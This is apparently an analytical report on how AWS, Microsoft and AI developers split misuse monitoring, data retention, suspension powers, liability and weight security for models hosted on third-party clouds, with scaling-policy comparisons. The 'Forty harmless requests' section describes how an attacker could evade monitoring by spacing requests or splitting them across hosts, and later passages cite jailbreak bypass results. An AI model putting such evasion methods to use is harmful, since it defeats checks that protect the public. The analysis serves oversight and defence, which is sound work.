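AWS's operators normally have no access to what customers send through Bedrock, a policy AWS calls "zero operator access". The exceptions depend mainly on the model. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS stores all traffic for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models, it stores only the traffic its classifiers flag, also for up to 30 days, and searches that traffic automatically. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI receives the stored text.

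AWS's abuse detection rules did not mention Claude Fable 5.2 in early November 2026, but a version of AWS's *Data retention* from later that month applies the same rule to it as to the two earlier models. The abuse detection rules limit human review to flagged traffic, but *Data retention* warns that AWS may review "any request" to a model of this kind. A law firm would want to know which document is right before sending a client's papers.

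Customers must explicitly agree to this. An administrator has to switch the account, or one project within it, to a setting called "aws_review", and until then Bedrock rejects every request to the Fable models. A company can also block the setting across its organisation, but it then can't use Fable on Bedrock. The setting doesn't expose a customer's other traffic. For example, AWS stores nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer has chosen.

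AWS says some developers require it to carry out human review "as a condition of access to their models". This is a rare public sign of a developer imposing a safety duty on a host. The published investment terms include no such requirement, so it presumably comes from the unpublished contract under which AWS sells Claude. Anthropic evidently had enough bargaining power to demand the review, even from a company that supplies much of its computing. The documents don't specify how many flagged requests AWS must read, how quickly it must read them, or whether it must tell Anthropic what it finds.

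### From Anthropic's reviewers to Amazon's

Until June 2026, Bedrock's main attraction for cautious customers was that their data stayed with AWS. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) said this was true of every earlier model on the service. When Fable 5 arrived, AWS made customers agree to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, which required 30 days of storage and human review. Fable 5 was an unusually sensitive product. Amazon had warned US officials about it, and it was subject to an export order that same month.

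AWS changed its contract to match. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded a new clause on June 9 that required customers of certain Anthropic models to consent to the transfer of their content to Anthropic. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* objected that AWS had given up its neutral position between customers and developers: "The broker is now a passthrough." The objection was fair, because customers who had chosen Bedrock to deal only with AWS now had to trust Anthropic as well or do without the model.

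Anthropic and AWS also described the arrangement differently. Anthropic told Bedrock customers that the retained data would stay in AWS, while AWS asked them to agree to its transfer. Customers who read both statements would not have known whether Anthropic's employees could see their prompts.

AWS removed the transfer clause on September 1, as ConductAtlas also recorded, but kept the clause that lets it review inputs and outputs after detecting a possible violation. It also extended storage and possible human review to users of Kiro, its programming tool, when they select certain models. The setting for sharing data with developers still exists, but AWS now says it shares none.

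Customers seem to have prompted much of this change. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Anthropic was retreating after enterprises complained, and that OpenAI had already adopted *zero data retention*, under which the provider stores no requests or answers. On Bedrock, Anthropic gave up its own access, but most customers' traffic could still be stored and reviewed. Whether this weakened the safeguard depends on AWS's reviewers. They can see all the Fable traffic on Bedrock, but Anthropic knows more about what its model can do, and only Anthropic could have compared an attack on Bedrock with one on its own service.

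### The exemption until December 31

Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced on September 1, 2026. The customer stores its traffic in its own cloud account and can use its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a moving window of that traffic for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any alerts directly to the customer, whose employees investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the traffic. Customers pay only for storage, and Anthropic plans to offer the service through all three large clouds as well as directly.

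Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes the aim as detecting misuse while maintaining zero data retention. "Zero data retention" here means that the customer, rather than Anthropic or the host, stores the data.

Until December 31, 2026, AWS stores no Fable 5 or 5.1 traffic on Bedrock from customers who qualify for the programme, even if the new system isn't ready for them. If it still isn't ready after that date, AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days, as it does for other customers. The system was close to ready in late November, when *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that it had entered public beta. In early November, AWS still described its part of the system, customer-managed keys and storage in the customer's own account, as a plan.

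AWS offers zero retention to qualifying customers for every Claude model that would otherwise require storage, including Fable 5.2. It gives the December date only for the two older models, but the same date probably applies to Fable 5.2. AWS decides each request for zero retention "in coordination with the model provider", so Anthropic has some say in which customers are exempt from monitoring, even though it cannot see into the service.

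The exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument. If detecting serious misuse requires stored traffic, then for four months nobody outside these companies could detect it in their Fable traffic. Anthropic can reasonably reply that large banks and hospitals are unlikely to be building weapons and have their own security teams, but that addresses only misuse by the companies themselves. Anthropic also cited the theft of enterprise customers' credentials as a reason for storing data, and a large company's credentials are a valuable target.

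The finished system should deal with theft much better. A bank that receives an alert about its own account will want to act on it and can identify the employee or machine involved. The system offers little protection when the customer is the wrongdoer, because the alert goes to that customer. Anthropic may rely on its choice of eligible customers to exclude such companies. That would make the choice an important safeguard, but Anthropic's announcement gives no criteria for it.

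### Who may suspend a customer

Monitoring achieves little unless someone can act on the result. The insurer that runs its claims software on Claude through Bedrock is bound by AWS's customer agreement, AWS's service terms and Anthropic's terms for Bedrock. Under the service terms AWS published in May 2026, anyone who uses another company's model on Bedrock also accepts that company's terms. Anthropic's terms incorporate its usage policy and its list of supported countries. The insurer must also follow AWS's own AI usage policy, which covers other companies' models too and forbids, among other things, deliberate disinformation, unlawful tracking and harassment.

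The customer agreement (AWS, 2026) lets AWS suspend the insurer immediately after giving notice if AWS reasonably determines that the insurer's use creates a security risk, could expose AWS or anyone else to liability, or seriously breaches the agreement. The insurer is responsible for its own users and must immediately cut off any user it finds breaking the rules.

Anthropic can suspend the insurer too. Its August 2025 terms, which AWS reproduces in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, allow this if Anthropic reasonably believes that the insurer or one of its users is violating the usage policy. Anthropic may also demand information to verify who the insurer is and what it uses Claude for. But AWS runs the service, and the terms don't specify how Anthropic would carry out a suspension.

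In its September 2024 terms for Bedrock, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it "may require that AWS suspend" a customer. It also disclosed that AWS sent it usage data, including notifications about how much a customer used the service or that someone had submitted harmful content. Anthropic's current terms for Bedrock are close to its general commercial terms and contain neither statement. AWS's service terms of May 2026 still allowed AWS to give a developer information about a customer's use, but not the content. Anthropic may therefore still receive such notices, but this provision doesn't require AWS to send them.

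Such a notice would be useful even without the text. If AWS reported that one account had triggered 200 flags in a week, Anthropic could question the customer, check whether the same company had an account on Anthropic's own service, and suspend that account if necessary. Cohere, another developer on Bedrock, seeks similar information through its terms, which require customers to report any user's breach immediately and to follow Cohere's instructions, which may include cutting off that user. These terms help more with careless customers than with dishonest ones, who may not report breaches.

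Under its agreement, AWS also normally gives customers 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function, but not if it has to deal with an emergency. The insurer's contract would therefore not prevent AWS from taking a dangerously faulty model offline at once.

### Who disclaims what

AWS supplies its services "as is" and gives no warranty for other companies' models. Anthropic supplies Claude and its answers on the same basis, and its 2024 terms added that it was not responsible for Bedrock. Under both contracts, the insurer must judge whether an answer suits its purpose, and liability is generally limited to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months.

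These limits have exceptions, and the exceptions favour AWS and Anthropic when someone misuses a model. Suppose one of the insurer's users uses Claude to help commit fraud, violating Anthropic's usage policy, and the victim sues both AWS and Anthropic. The insurer has generally promised to defend both companies and cover their losses, and the limit on liability doesn't apply to that promise. AWS and Anthropic make some uncapped promises too, but those cover intellectual property claims. The insurer might therefore pay for misuse that AWS was better placed to detect.

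The public terms also contain no firm promise to detect misuse. AWS's May terms stated only that Bedrock "may use" automated detection. The June version is firmer about storage. It states that Bedrock stores traffic for certain models to detect violations, but it doesn't guarantee that AWS will find them. A customer can't easily complain that AWS missed an attack, and an outsider harmed by one has no contract with AWS. If anyone can hold AWS to a monitoring standard by contract, it is probably Anthropic.

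This arrangement gives customers a strong financial reason to police their own users, whom they often know best. But it works badly if customers can't see what those users did. According to AWS's *Designing Trust and Safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*, Bedrock's logging for customers is off by default. When AWS suspects abuse, it sends the customer a report with a small sample of prompt identifiers and expects an acknowledgement within 24 hours. An insurer that never turned on logging would have no record of the prompts those identifiers refer to.

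### Filters and exemptions on Azure

Microsoft gives customers more choice over filtering. According to its 2025 documentation for OpenAI's models, the standard filter rated content in each category as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and blocked medium and high by default. Customers could make the filter stricter or looser themselves, but they needed Microsoft's approval to turn it off or to label content without blocking it.

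Monitoring is separate from filtering. Microsoft's system selects samples for review, which Microsoft may keep for up to 30 days. Customers with highly sensitive data can apply for an exemption, under which Microsoft doesn't store their prompts and answers for human review. Microsoft warned that detection may be less accurate for these customers. It could still notify them of suspected abuse, and expected them to respond to avoid losing the service.

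A customer could in principle obtain both approvals. This might suit a police force analysing violent evidence, because the force needs a loose filter and can't let outsiders read its files. Having both approvals would also remove two of the host's protections, leaving the model's own training, any remaining automated checks, and the customer's controls. Whom Microsoft approves would then matter more than any filter setting.

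AWS sets its storage rules by model and exempts particular customers. Microsoft's rules for OpenAI's models started from a common standard, and customers could apply for an exemption. AWS's approach has the advantage of applying the strictest monitoring to the most capable Claude models without reducing privacy for customers who use older ones. Microsoft has to consider each customer's reasons for wanting less oversight, which is more work but lets it take account of who the customer is.

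Anthropic operates Claude in Microsoft's Foundry, so Anthropic's rules apply there. The 30-day storage requirement that Anthropic introduced in June 2026 was set per Azure subscription, the unit in which Microsoft bills and manages a customer's services. A customer with zero retention had to create a separate subscription to use Fable 5. Two teams in one company can therefore use the same Microsoft service, one with OpenAI's models and the other with Claude, and have different companies monitor their use for misuse.

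### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

A host can sue people who abuse its service as well as suspend their accounts. In December 2024 Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft accused them of gaining access to its customers' accounts for Azure's OpenAI service and selling that access. Buyers had used it to make harmful material, including intimate images of celebrities without their consent. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation.

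Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. In February 2025 it amended its complaint to name four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It also said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in several countries.

Microsoft was better placed than OpenAI to bring this case because it held the account records, had contracts with the customers whose accounts the group had used, and could claim that the intruders had broken into its own systems. A developer without access to Azure's traffic would have had far less evidence. Suspension can be the wrong penalty for this kind of abuse. The accounts belonged to paying customers, so closing them permanently would have punished the victims, and the group could have moved on to other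 accounts.

Microsoft sued after people had already made the images, and it had a strong commercial reason to pursue a group that was reselling its service. It is less certain that a host would do the same to a paying customer who quietly misused a model. Still, losing a website and being named in a lawsuit is a more serious setback for an attacker than a suspended account, which is a minor one. Few developers could have applied the same pressure without the host's records.

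### Forty harmless requests

Suppose someone uses a company's account to send 40 requests over three weeks. One is for a summary of a hospital's job advertisements, another is for a list of the software those advertisements mention, and another is for a polite message in the style of an IT department. Each request is harmless alone and no classifier flags any of them, but together they suggest that someone is preparing to break into the hospital. The table shows who could notice this pattern under Microsoft's 2025 rules for OpenAI's models on Azure.

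| Arrangement | What remains of the 40 requests | Who could notice the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model on Bedrock | Nothing at AWS, which keeps only flagged traffic | The customer, if it turned on logging |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nothing at AWS | The customer, if it turned on logging |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock, standard rules | All 40 at AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS; also the customer, if it turned on logging |
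| Claude Fable on Bedrock, temporary exemption | Nothing at AWS | The customer, if it turned on logging |
| Claude Fable with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | All 40, in the customer's own storage | Anthropic's automated systems, which alert the customer |
| OpenAI model on Azure, standard rules | Any samples Microsoft's system selects, perhaps none | Microsoft, if the account's behaviour looks abusive; also the customer, if it keeps logs |
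| OpenAI model on Azure, monitoring exemption | Nothing stored for human review | Mainly the customer, if it keeps logs |
| Claude Fable on Anthropic's own service, standard rules | All 40 at Anthropic, for 30 days | Anthropic; also the customer, if it keeps logs |

For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic. This protects privacy and works against an attacker who repeatedly sends forbidden requests, such as one trying hundreds of jailbreaks. It fails against someone whose requests are never flagged, because AWS discards them before it can find a pattern. The standard rule for Fable avoids this problem but requires storing everyone's traffic.

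Storing requests makes detection possible but does not guarantee it. AWS's automated search would have to connect a job advertisement with a polite email among a very large number of innocent requests, and its human reviewers look mainly at what the classifiers have flagged. An attacker could also make detection harder by spreading the requests out. At one a day, they would take 40 days to send, and AWS could have deleted the first ten before the last arrived.

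The customer appears in nearly every row of the table, which helps if the sender is a thief or a dishonest employee. If the company itself is planning the break-in, only the arrangements that let AWS, Microsoft or Anthropic examine the traffic independently help. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the company would receive the warning and learn that its plan was detectable.

An attacker can defeat even the stricter arrangements by splitting requests between hosts. If 20 requests go to Fable on Bedrock and 20 to an OpenAI model on Azure, AWS has only half of them and Microsoft has at most the other half. Neither developer has access to the stored text. Without exchanging customers' prompts, the hosts could make such misuse easier to detect by telling each other and the developers which accounts they had suspended and for what kind of misuse. AWS's service terms already let it share this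 information with a developer about the use of that developer's model, but not about the use of a rival's.

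## What developers' and hosts' scaling policies promise

The contracts between developers and hosts are mostly secret, but the companies' *scaling policies*, in which they commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, are public. Although a company usually writes its own policy and can rewrite it, these policies show who has publicly accepted responsibility for a model that runs on another company's cloud. In 2025 Anthropic explicitly accepted this responsibility in a clause it has since removed.

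### The third-party environments clause

Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, promising not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) groups the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It requires the third level, ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

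ASL-3 included a deployment standard, meant to prevent misuse, and a security standard, meant to prevent theft of the weights. The first six of the deployment standard's seven criteria required Anthropic to work out how attackers might misuse the model, build several layers of defence, red-team them, fix jailbreaks quickly, monitor whether the safeguards still worked, and control which trusted users got a less restricted version. The seventh, headed "Third-party environments", required Anthropic to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria above", even where a partner had "a different set of safeguards". The security standard ended with the same clause.

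The clause required the same level of protection everywhere but allowed different methods. A host could have run its own classifier in place of Anthropic's if Anthropic could show that the whole system still resisted persistent misuse. But Anthropic could not excuse weak monitoring on Bedrock on the grounds that AWS ran the service. It had accepted roughly the accountability that CoSAI's framework later assigned to developers. This accountability was more reasonable in Anthropic's case because Anthropic had volunteered for it and could refuse to supply a new model to an uncooperative host.

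The clause bound only Anthropic. Amazon and Google had not signed the policy, so Anthropic had to secure their help through its contracts. It also required Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

Anthropic had to set out its evidence that it met the standard in a report, which its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer used to make the decision. If the evidence fell short, Anthropic had to restrict the model, first with interim measures such as more sensitive monitoring. If those were not enough, it had to withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. Read strictly, the policy could have obliged Anthropic to pull the model from a partner's cloud because of a serious weakness there, whether or not its contract allowed it to.

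Anthropic conceded in a footnote to the deployment standard that a model might be unable to pass the required red-teaming if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation. A host that offered such fine-tuning for an ASL-3 model could therefore have put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. The Claude model that AWS let customers fine-tune in 2024 was small and needed only ASL-2 protections.

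The clause was also vague. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that the ASL-3 deployment criteria, including this one, described high-level outcomes without measurable protocols. Anthropic's own reading supports the criticism. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adopted a "largely qualitative" interpretation, under which the company had to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. Anthropic argued, fairly, that nobody could yet measure the risk with confidence, but its interpretation left outsiders with no figure for judging whether Claude was as well protected on Bedrock as on Anthropic's own service.

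### What Anthropic reported about its partners

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed this level, though it had not established that it did. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) addresses the third-party clause in two short table entries, one for each standard.

The deployment entry states that the real-time classifiers were "consistent across environments" and that the access controls were uniform. At first, these classifiers covered only biological weapons. The entry suggests that Anthropic designed the weapons classifiers used on partners' platforms, but it doesn't specify who operated them or whether Anthropic could check that they were running.

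Tests of an earlier version show what protection a host would lose by omitting the classifiers. In a public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours on average. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to defeat because they were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms. The results are relevant to Bedrock only if Bedrock runs comparable classifiers.

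The entry is less reassuring about monitoring that takes place after the model answers. Anthropic reported that this monitoring, and its rapid response to jailbreaks, covered all environments "with some technical implementation differences". The phrase could refer to minor engineering details or to a gap in coverage. Anthropic expected an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. AWS, for example, could not find that pattern in Claude Opus 4.8 traffic because it doesn't store any of that traffic. Scanning each exchange and then discarding it would still fit Anthropic's description.

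Rapid response raises a similar problem. Anthropic said it could often adjust its classifiers against a new jailbreak within one to ten days. Someone also has to install the new version on any service that the host runs, and the launch report sets no separate deadline for that. Two other measures depend less on the host, because Anthropic can learn of a jailbreak through them without seeing any host's traffic. It pays outsiders who report serious jailbreaks, and it hires companies to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

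The security entry is firmer, stating that partners "must implement equivalent security controls". The controls it lists include multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, protection against malicious insiders, audit logs and penetration testing. Critics have disputed whether the hosts protected the weights well enough to satisfy the policy.

### How the clause disappeared

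On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy, which had promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that this promise could backfire, because if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also asks for a convincing argument that a model is safe, instead of listing detailed controls for future levels of capability, which Anthropic had found too rigid.

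The third-party clause was one item in such a list. It is missing from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2. Anthropic described the changes since version 3.0 as mostly clarifications, so it almost certainly removed the clause in February, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic calls that version a "comprehensive rewrite" but doesn't list the clause's removal.

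Anthropic has revised the policy three times since then without restoring the clause. In April it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports, in May it redefined a threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and in July it changed several rules about those reports. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was still current when the company updated its policy page on December 2.

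Other commitments still cover some of what the clause did. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the original ones, and makes no exception for partners' clouds. The Responsible Scaling Officer still reviews deployment contracts. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report that covers all its publicly deployed models and describes the safeguards for each. These reports have to cover Claude on Bedrock because it is publicly deployed.

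However, the reports are organized by model and don't cover each cloud separately. Anthropic could accurately describe Fable's classifiers and monitoring on its own service and leave out how AWS's monitoring differs. The policy asks for candour, and a candid report would mention a serious difference, but the old clause required Anthropic to address the question even if it thought the difference was minor.

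Anthropic must also keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes, or else track and report noteworthy changes. This could be useful for hosted models. For example, if a report had relied on Anthropic's access to Fable traffic on Bedrock, Anthropic would have had to explain the loss of that access in September 2026. But the policy lets Anthropic redact material to meet contractual obligations to third parties, so a confidentiality term in a host's contract could keep the explanation out of the public version. Since July, Anthropic has at least had to disclose that a redaction exists.

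Removing the old clause probably harmed public accountability more than it harmed the safeguards. Anthropic's public answer to the clause was brief, and nothing in the new policy permits weaker protection on a partner's cloud. Still, a one-line requirement to report differences between platforms would fit easily into the Risk Reports, and without one, Anthropic can avoid the subject.

### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

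Anthropic published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect the following month. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control over AI. It also covers the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents. Anthropic later added harmful manipulation to the list. Neither summary mentions models on partners' clouds.

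It matters which of the two documents contains a promise, because Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and its board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it praised the law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". About two months after that announcement, Anthropic dropped the third-party clause, which was in the voluntary policy.

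Anthropic says its contracts require vendors that store, process or host its data or infrastructure to maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. If these terms apply to Amazon and Google, they carry over some of the old clause's security requirements. They would do little about misuse, because a host with excellent security can still fail to notice a customer asking about pathogens.

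### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Both frameworks date from 2025, and neither contains a clause like Anthropic's on partners' environments.

OpenAI's framework applies to the frontier models that OpenAI releases, which would include those it supplies to Azure and Bedrock. It also calls for a new assessment if the conditions of a model's release change so much that the earlier assessment no longer fits, for example if OpenAI allows fine-tuning or releases the weights. Moving a model to a host with different monitoring could reasonably count as such a change, but OpenAI would decide whether it did.

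Moving a model to a new cloud could affect its safeguards. For GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute lists refusal training, real-time classifiers, enforcement against individual accounts, and identifiers that help trace misuse through the API. Only the refusal training moves with the model. On Azure or Bedrock, the customer's account is with Microsoft or AWS, so OpenAI needs the host's help to act against it. The institute also criticised OpenAI's framework for giving only illustrative examples of safeguards, which makes it harder to judge whether a host's version is good enough.

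Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before the general release of a model that reaches one of its critical capability levels. Its policy has no partner clause, but this matters less for Google because it mostly runs Gemini on its own cloud. Google also sells a version of Gemini that organisations can run in their own data centres, where it is presumably less able to monitor use. A good safety case would need to address that difference, though no clause specifically requires it.

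The DeepMind framework is written for Google's own models, so it doesn't govern the Claude and GPT models on Google's cloud. Google's service terms cover those models, and may protect people better than a scaling policy would because customers have to accept them. But the terms regulate customers and don't publicly commit Google to refusing a model that is too dangerous.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks

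Amazon and Microsoft published their frameworks in February 2025, after promising to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework commits the company not to deploy a frontier model that exceeds certain risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The commitment applies only to models Amazon developed itself, such as Nova, and so excludes the Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models on Bedrock.

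The danger from a model doesn't depend on who trained it. Someone seeking help with a weapon on Bedrock would choose the most capable model available, which may well be one that Amazon's framework leaves out. There are reasonable arguments for this limit. The developer knows its model best, it would be wasteful for three hosts to repeat every dangerous-capability test, and a host might use the results to disadvantage a competitor. But Amazon could accept the developer's test results and still promise to withhold any model that exceeds Amazon's thresholds.

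In September 2026, Amazon publicly called for rigorous testing. This is weaker than a commitment in the framework, and it gives Bedrock's customers no assurance about Claude unless Amazon also accepts a duty to test the models it hosts.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework is less clear about which models it covers. It applies to Microsoft's most advanced models, which could in theory include the most advanced models Microsoft sells. The procedure suggests a narrower meaning, because Microsoft looks for early signs of dangerous capabilities both during and after a model's initial training, and it can check during training only if it trains the model itself. The framework is therefore a poor fit for Claude or Grok, which other companies train, and it contains no clear promise to assess them.

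In practice, Microsoft has gone further than this. It reviewed OpenAI's models through the two companies' joint safety board, and it tested Grok 4 before selling it. It also published warnings about some Grok models, but included none in its listing for a later one. With a written commitment, customers would know which tests to expect for each model.

The table compares the policies. Anthropic and OpenAI don't run cloud services for other developers' models, so the last column doesn't apply to them.

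| Policy | Company's own models on others' clouds | Others' models on its cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Yes, explicitly for models that need ASL-3 | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Yes, as publicly deployed models; no separate duty for partners' platforms | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Yes, by implication | Not applicable |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Yes, by implication | No |
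| Amazon (2025) | Yes, by implication | No |
| Microsoft (2025) | Yes, by implication | No clear commitment |

### Where a model falls between two policies

The widest gap concerns downloadable models from developers without a scaling policy. DeepSeek is not among the twelve companies in METR's comparison, and Amazon's framework doesn't cover DeepSeek's models on Bedrock. AWS still applies its usage policy to customers who use them, but neither DeepSeek's policies nor Amazon's would require AWS to stop selling the models if they reached a certain level of capability.

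It is harder to tell whether Microsoft's framework, which is about Microsoft's models, covers retrained models. Microsoft gave its version of DeepSeek's R1 a new name and new safety training, so one could call it a Microsoft model. But the framework would have required the first checks during initial training, which DeepSeek had done. A customer's fine-tuned copy of a GPT model raises the same difficulty, because OpenAI assessed the original. Microsoft tests such copies on Azure, but as part of its fine-tuning service.

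Anthropic's policy covers Claude on Amazon Bedrock, but it may allow safety fixes to arrive there later than on Anthropic's own service. Suppose someone finds a jailbreak that gets a Claude model to give instructions for a biological weapon. Anthropic updates the classifiers on its own service in four days, but the update takes another three weeks to reach Bedrock. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have needed to document how it could fix such faults promptly on a partner's platform, and a three-week delay would have been hard to defend. Under the current policy, Anthropic must keep its protections robust and report noteworthy departures from the practices it has described, but it could decide that a temporary delay at one host was not noteworthy. Amazon's framework doesn't apply, because Amazon didn't develop Claude. Both companies could therefore claim to have followed their policies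 while the jailbreak kept working on Bedrock.

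## Model weights in partners' data centres

Nobody can recall model weights once they are stolen, whereas a host that is three weeks late with a new classifier can still install it. In 2025 Anthropic said that its partners had to protect Claude's weights with security controls equivalent to its own. Outsiders can't inspect the partners' controls, and in November 2025 a public argument began over whether they met Anthropic's own policy.

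### Why the host has a copy

A frontier model can have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. The chips combine these numbers with a user's question to answer it, so they need both unencrypted at that moment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are not yet practical for models of this size. A host that serves a model from data centres on three continents therefore needs at least one copy of the weights on each.

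A developer that runs its own service has a similar problem, because it often rents the machines. The commentator elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, notes that Anthropic uses all three large clouds and several kinds of chip, and argues that its weights are only as safe as the least secure of them. Adding a host can therefore weaken a model's protection even if every earlier host was careful.

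A criminal or terrorist group that stole the weights would escape most of the safeguards, but would still need many expensive chips to run the model. A rival developer already has the chips and would be more interested in learning how the model works, which could save it years of research. Anthropic stores its weights, its most valuable secret, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop competing models.

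### The argument of November 2025

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that Microsoft would begin selling Claude. The same day habryka, who writes on the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably already breaking its scaling policy. The argument concerned models that needed ASL-3 protection, and it had four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anthropic promised that these models would be highly protected against most attackers, and it listed "corporate espionage teams" among them. The list made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
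2. Those three companies keep Claude's weights in many of their data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of them approved an attempt at theft, that company's team could get physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could obtain the weights.
5. Anthropic is therefore not highly protected against these teams, and its promise is not met.

Nobody in the exchange disputed that the hosts had the weights. The premise about access was less certain, because habryka had not seen Anthropic's contracts and assumed that Claude ran in ordinary data centres without special precautions.

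Critics replied that no such theft would ever happen, because it would be a felony and Microsoft would lose far more by being caught than it could gain. That is a good reason to think theft unlikely, and habryka largely agreed, estimating about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. But Anthropic had promised protection against a type of attacker, whether or not that attacker had a good reason to try, so deterrence alone would not fulfil the promise.

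The aim was more to test whether Anthropic would follow its policy as written than to improve its security. habryka was unsure whether better security at Anthropic would be good for the world, since companies might race less if rivals could easily steal the results.

### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for partners, but could not discuss particular partnerships. The officer rejected the argument's conclusion but did not identify which premise was false.

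A second Anthropic employee rejected the first premise, arguing that the policy had not covered this threat since its revision of May 14, 2025. After that revision, Anthropic still promised protection against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have that access or can request it for a limited time, from the ASL-3 security standard. If a host's managers and technicians are insiders, those who could reach the machines are sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic had not promised protection against them.

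In reply, habryka argued that "insiders" meant Anthropic's own staff. The policy listed "internal employees" as a separate kind of attacker and covered partners' environments in a different clause. On the wider reading, Anthropic could send its weights to the head of a rival company, watch that person misuse them, and still have kept its promise. That reading would also exempt some 2,000 to 3,000 people by habryka's estimate, rather than the 50 to 100 that readers of the policy had expected.

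The employee found the wider reading natural and pointed to a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. People with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and their employers already have reasons to vet them and keep their number small. At this level of capability, the employee was also mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups, and didn't think theft by Microsoft or Google would add much to that danger.

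The employee then changed position, explaining that "sophisticated insiders" had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves. The employee didn't know why the policy used the broader phrase about systems that process the weights. A host's staff who could reach the machines but weren't authorised to handle the weights were therefore covered after all. The employee believed that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but said that the decision was up to others and mentioned not knowing some details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security.

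With that clarification, the employee accepted most of the first premise and rejected the fourth, that physical access would be enough to obtain the weights, while habryka still accepted all four. The promise now left out only people at a host whom Anthropic had authorised to handle the weights, and the number of such people was not publicly known.

Habryka had the better case on the wording. The policy lists internal employees and partners separately, so it would be strange for "insiders" to include thousands of partners' employees. The Anthropic employee promised to argue for clearer language. The exchange couldn't settle whether the hosts' staff could actually obtain the weights, because Anthropic kept the evidence confidential.

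AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* states that no AWS employee or system can log in to the machines that run on Nitro, its own security hardware, or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. The security company NCC Group reviewed this claim in 2023. This is good evidence that a dishonest technician acting alone couldn't steal model weights. It is weaker evidence that the weights would be safe if AWS's own executives approved the theft, because AWS designs the hardware that is supposed to keep AWS out.

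Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, but that promise alone can't resolve the dispute. If the 2025 standard never covered a host's executives, Anthropic can maintain it without protecting the weights from them. The third-party clause is also gone, so outsiders have less basis for an argument than habryka had.

### How confidential computing works

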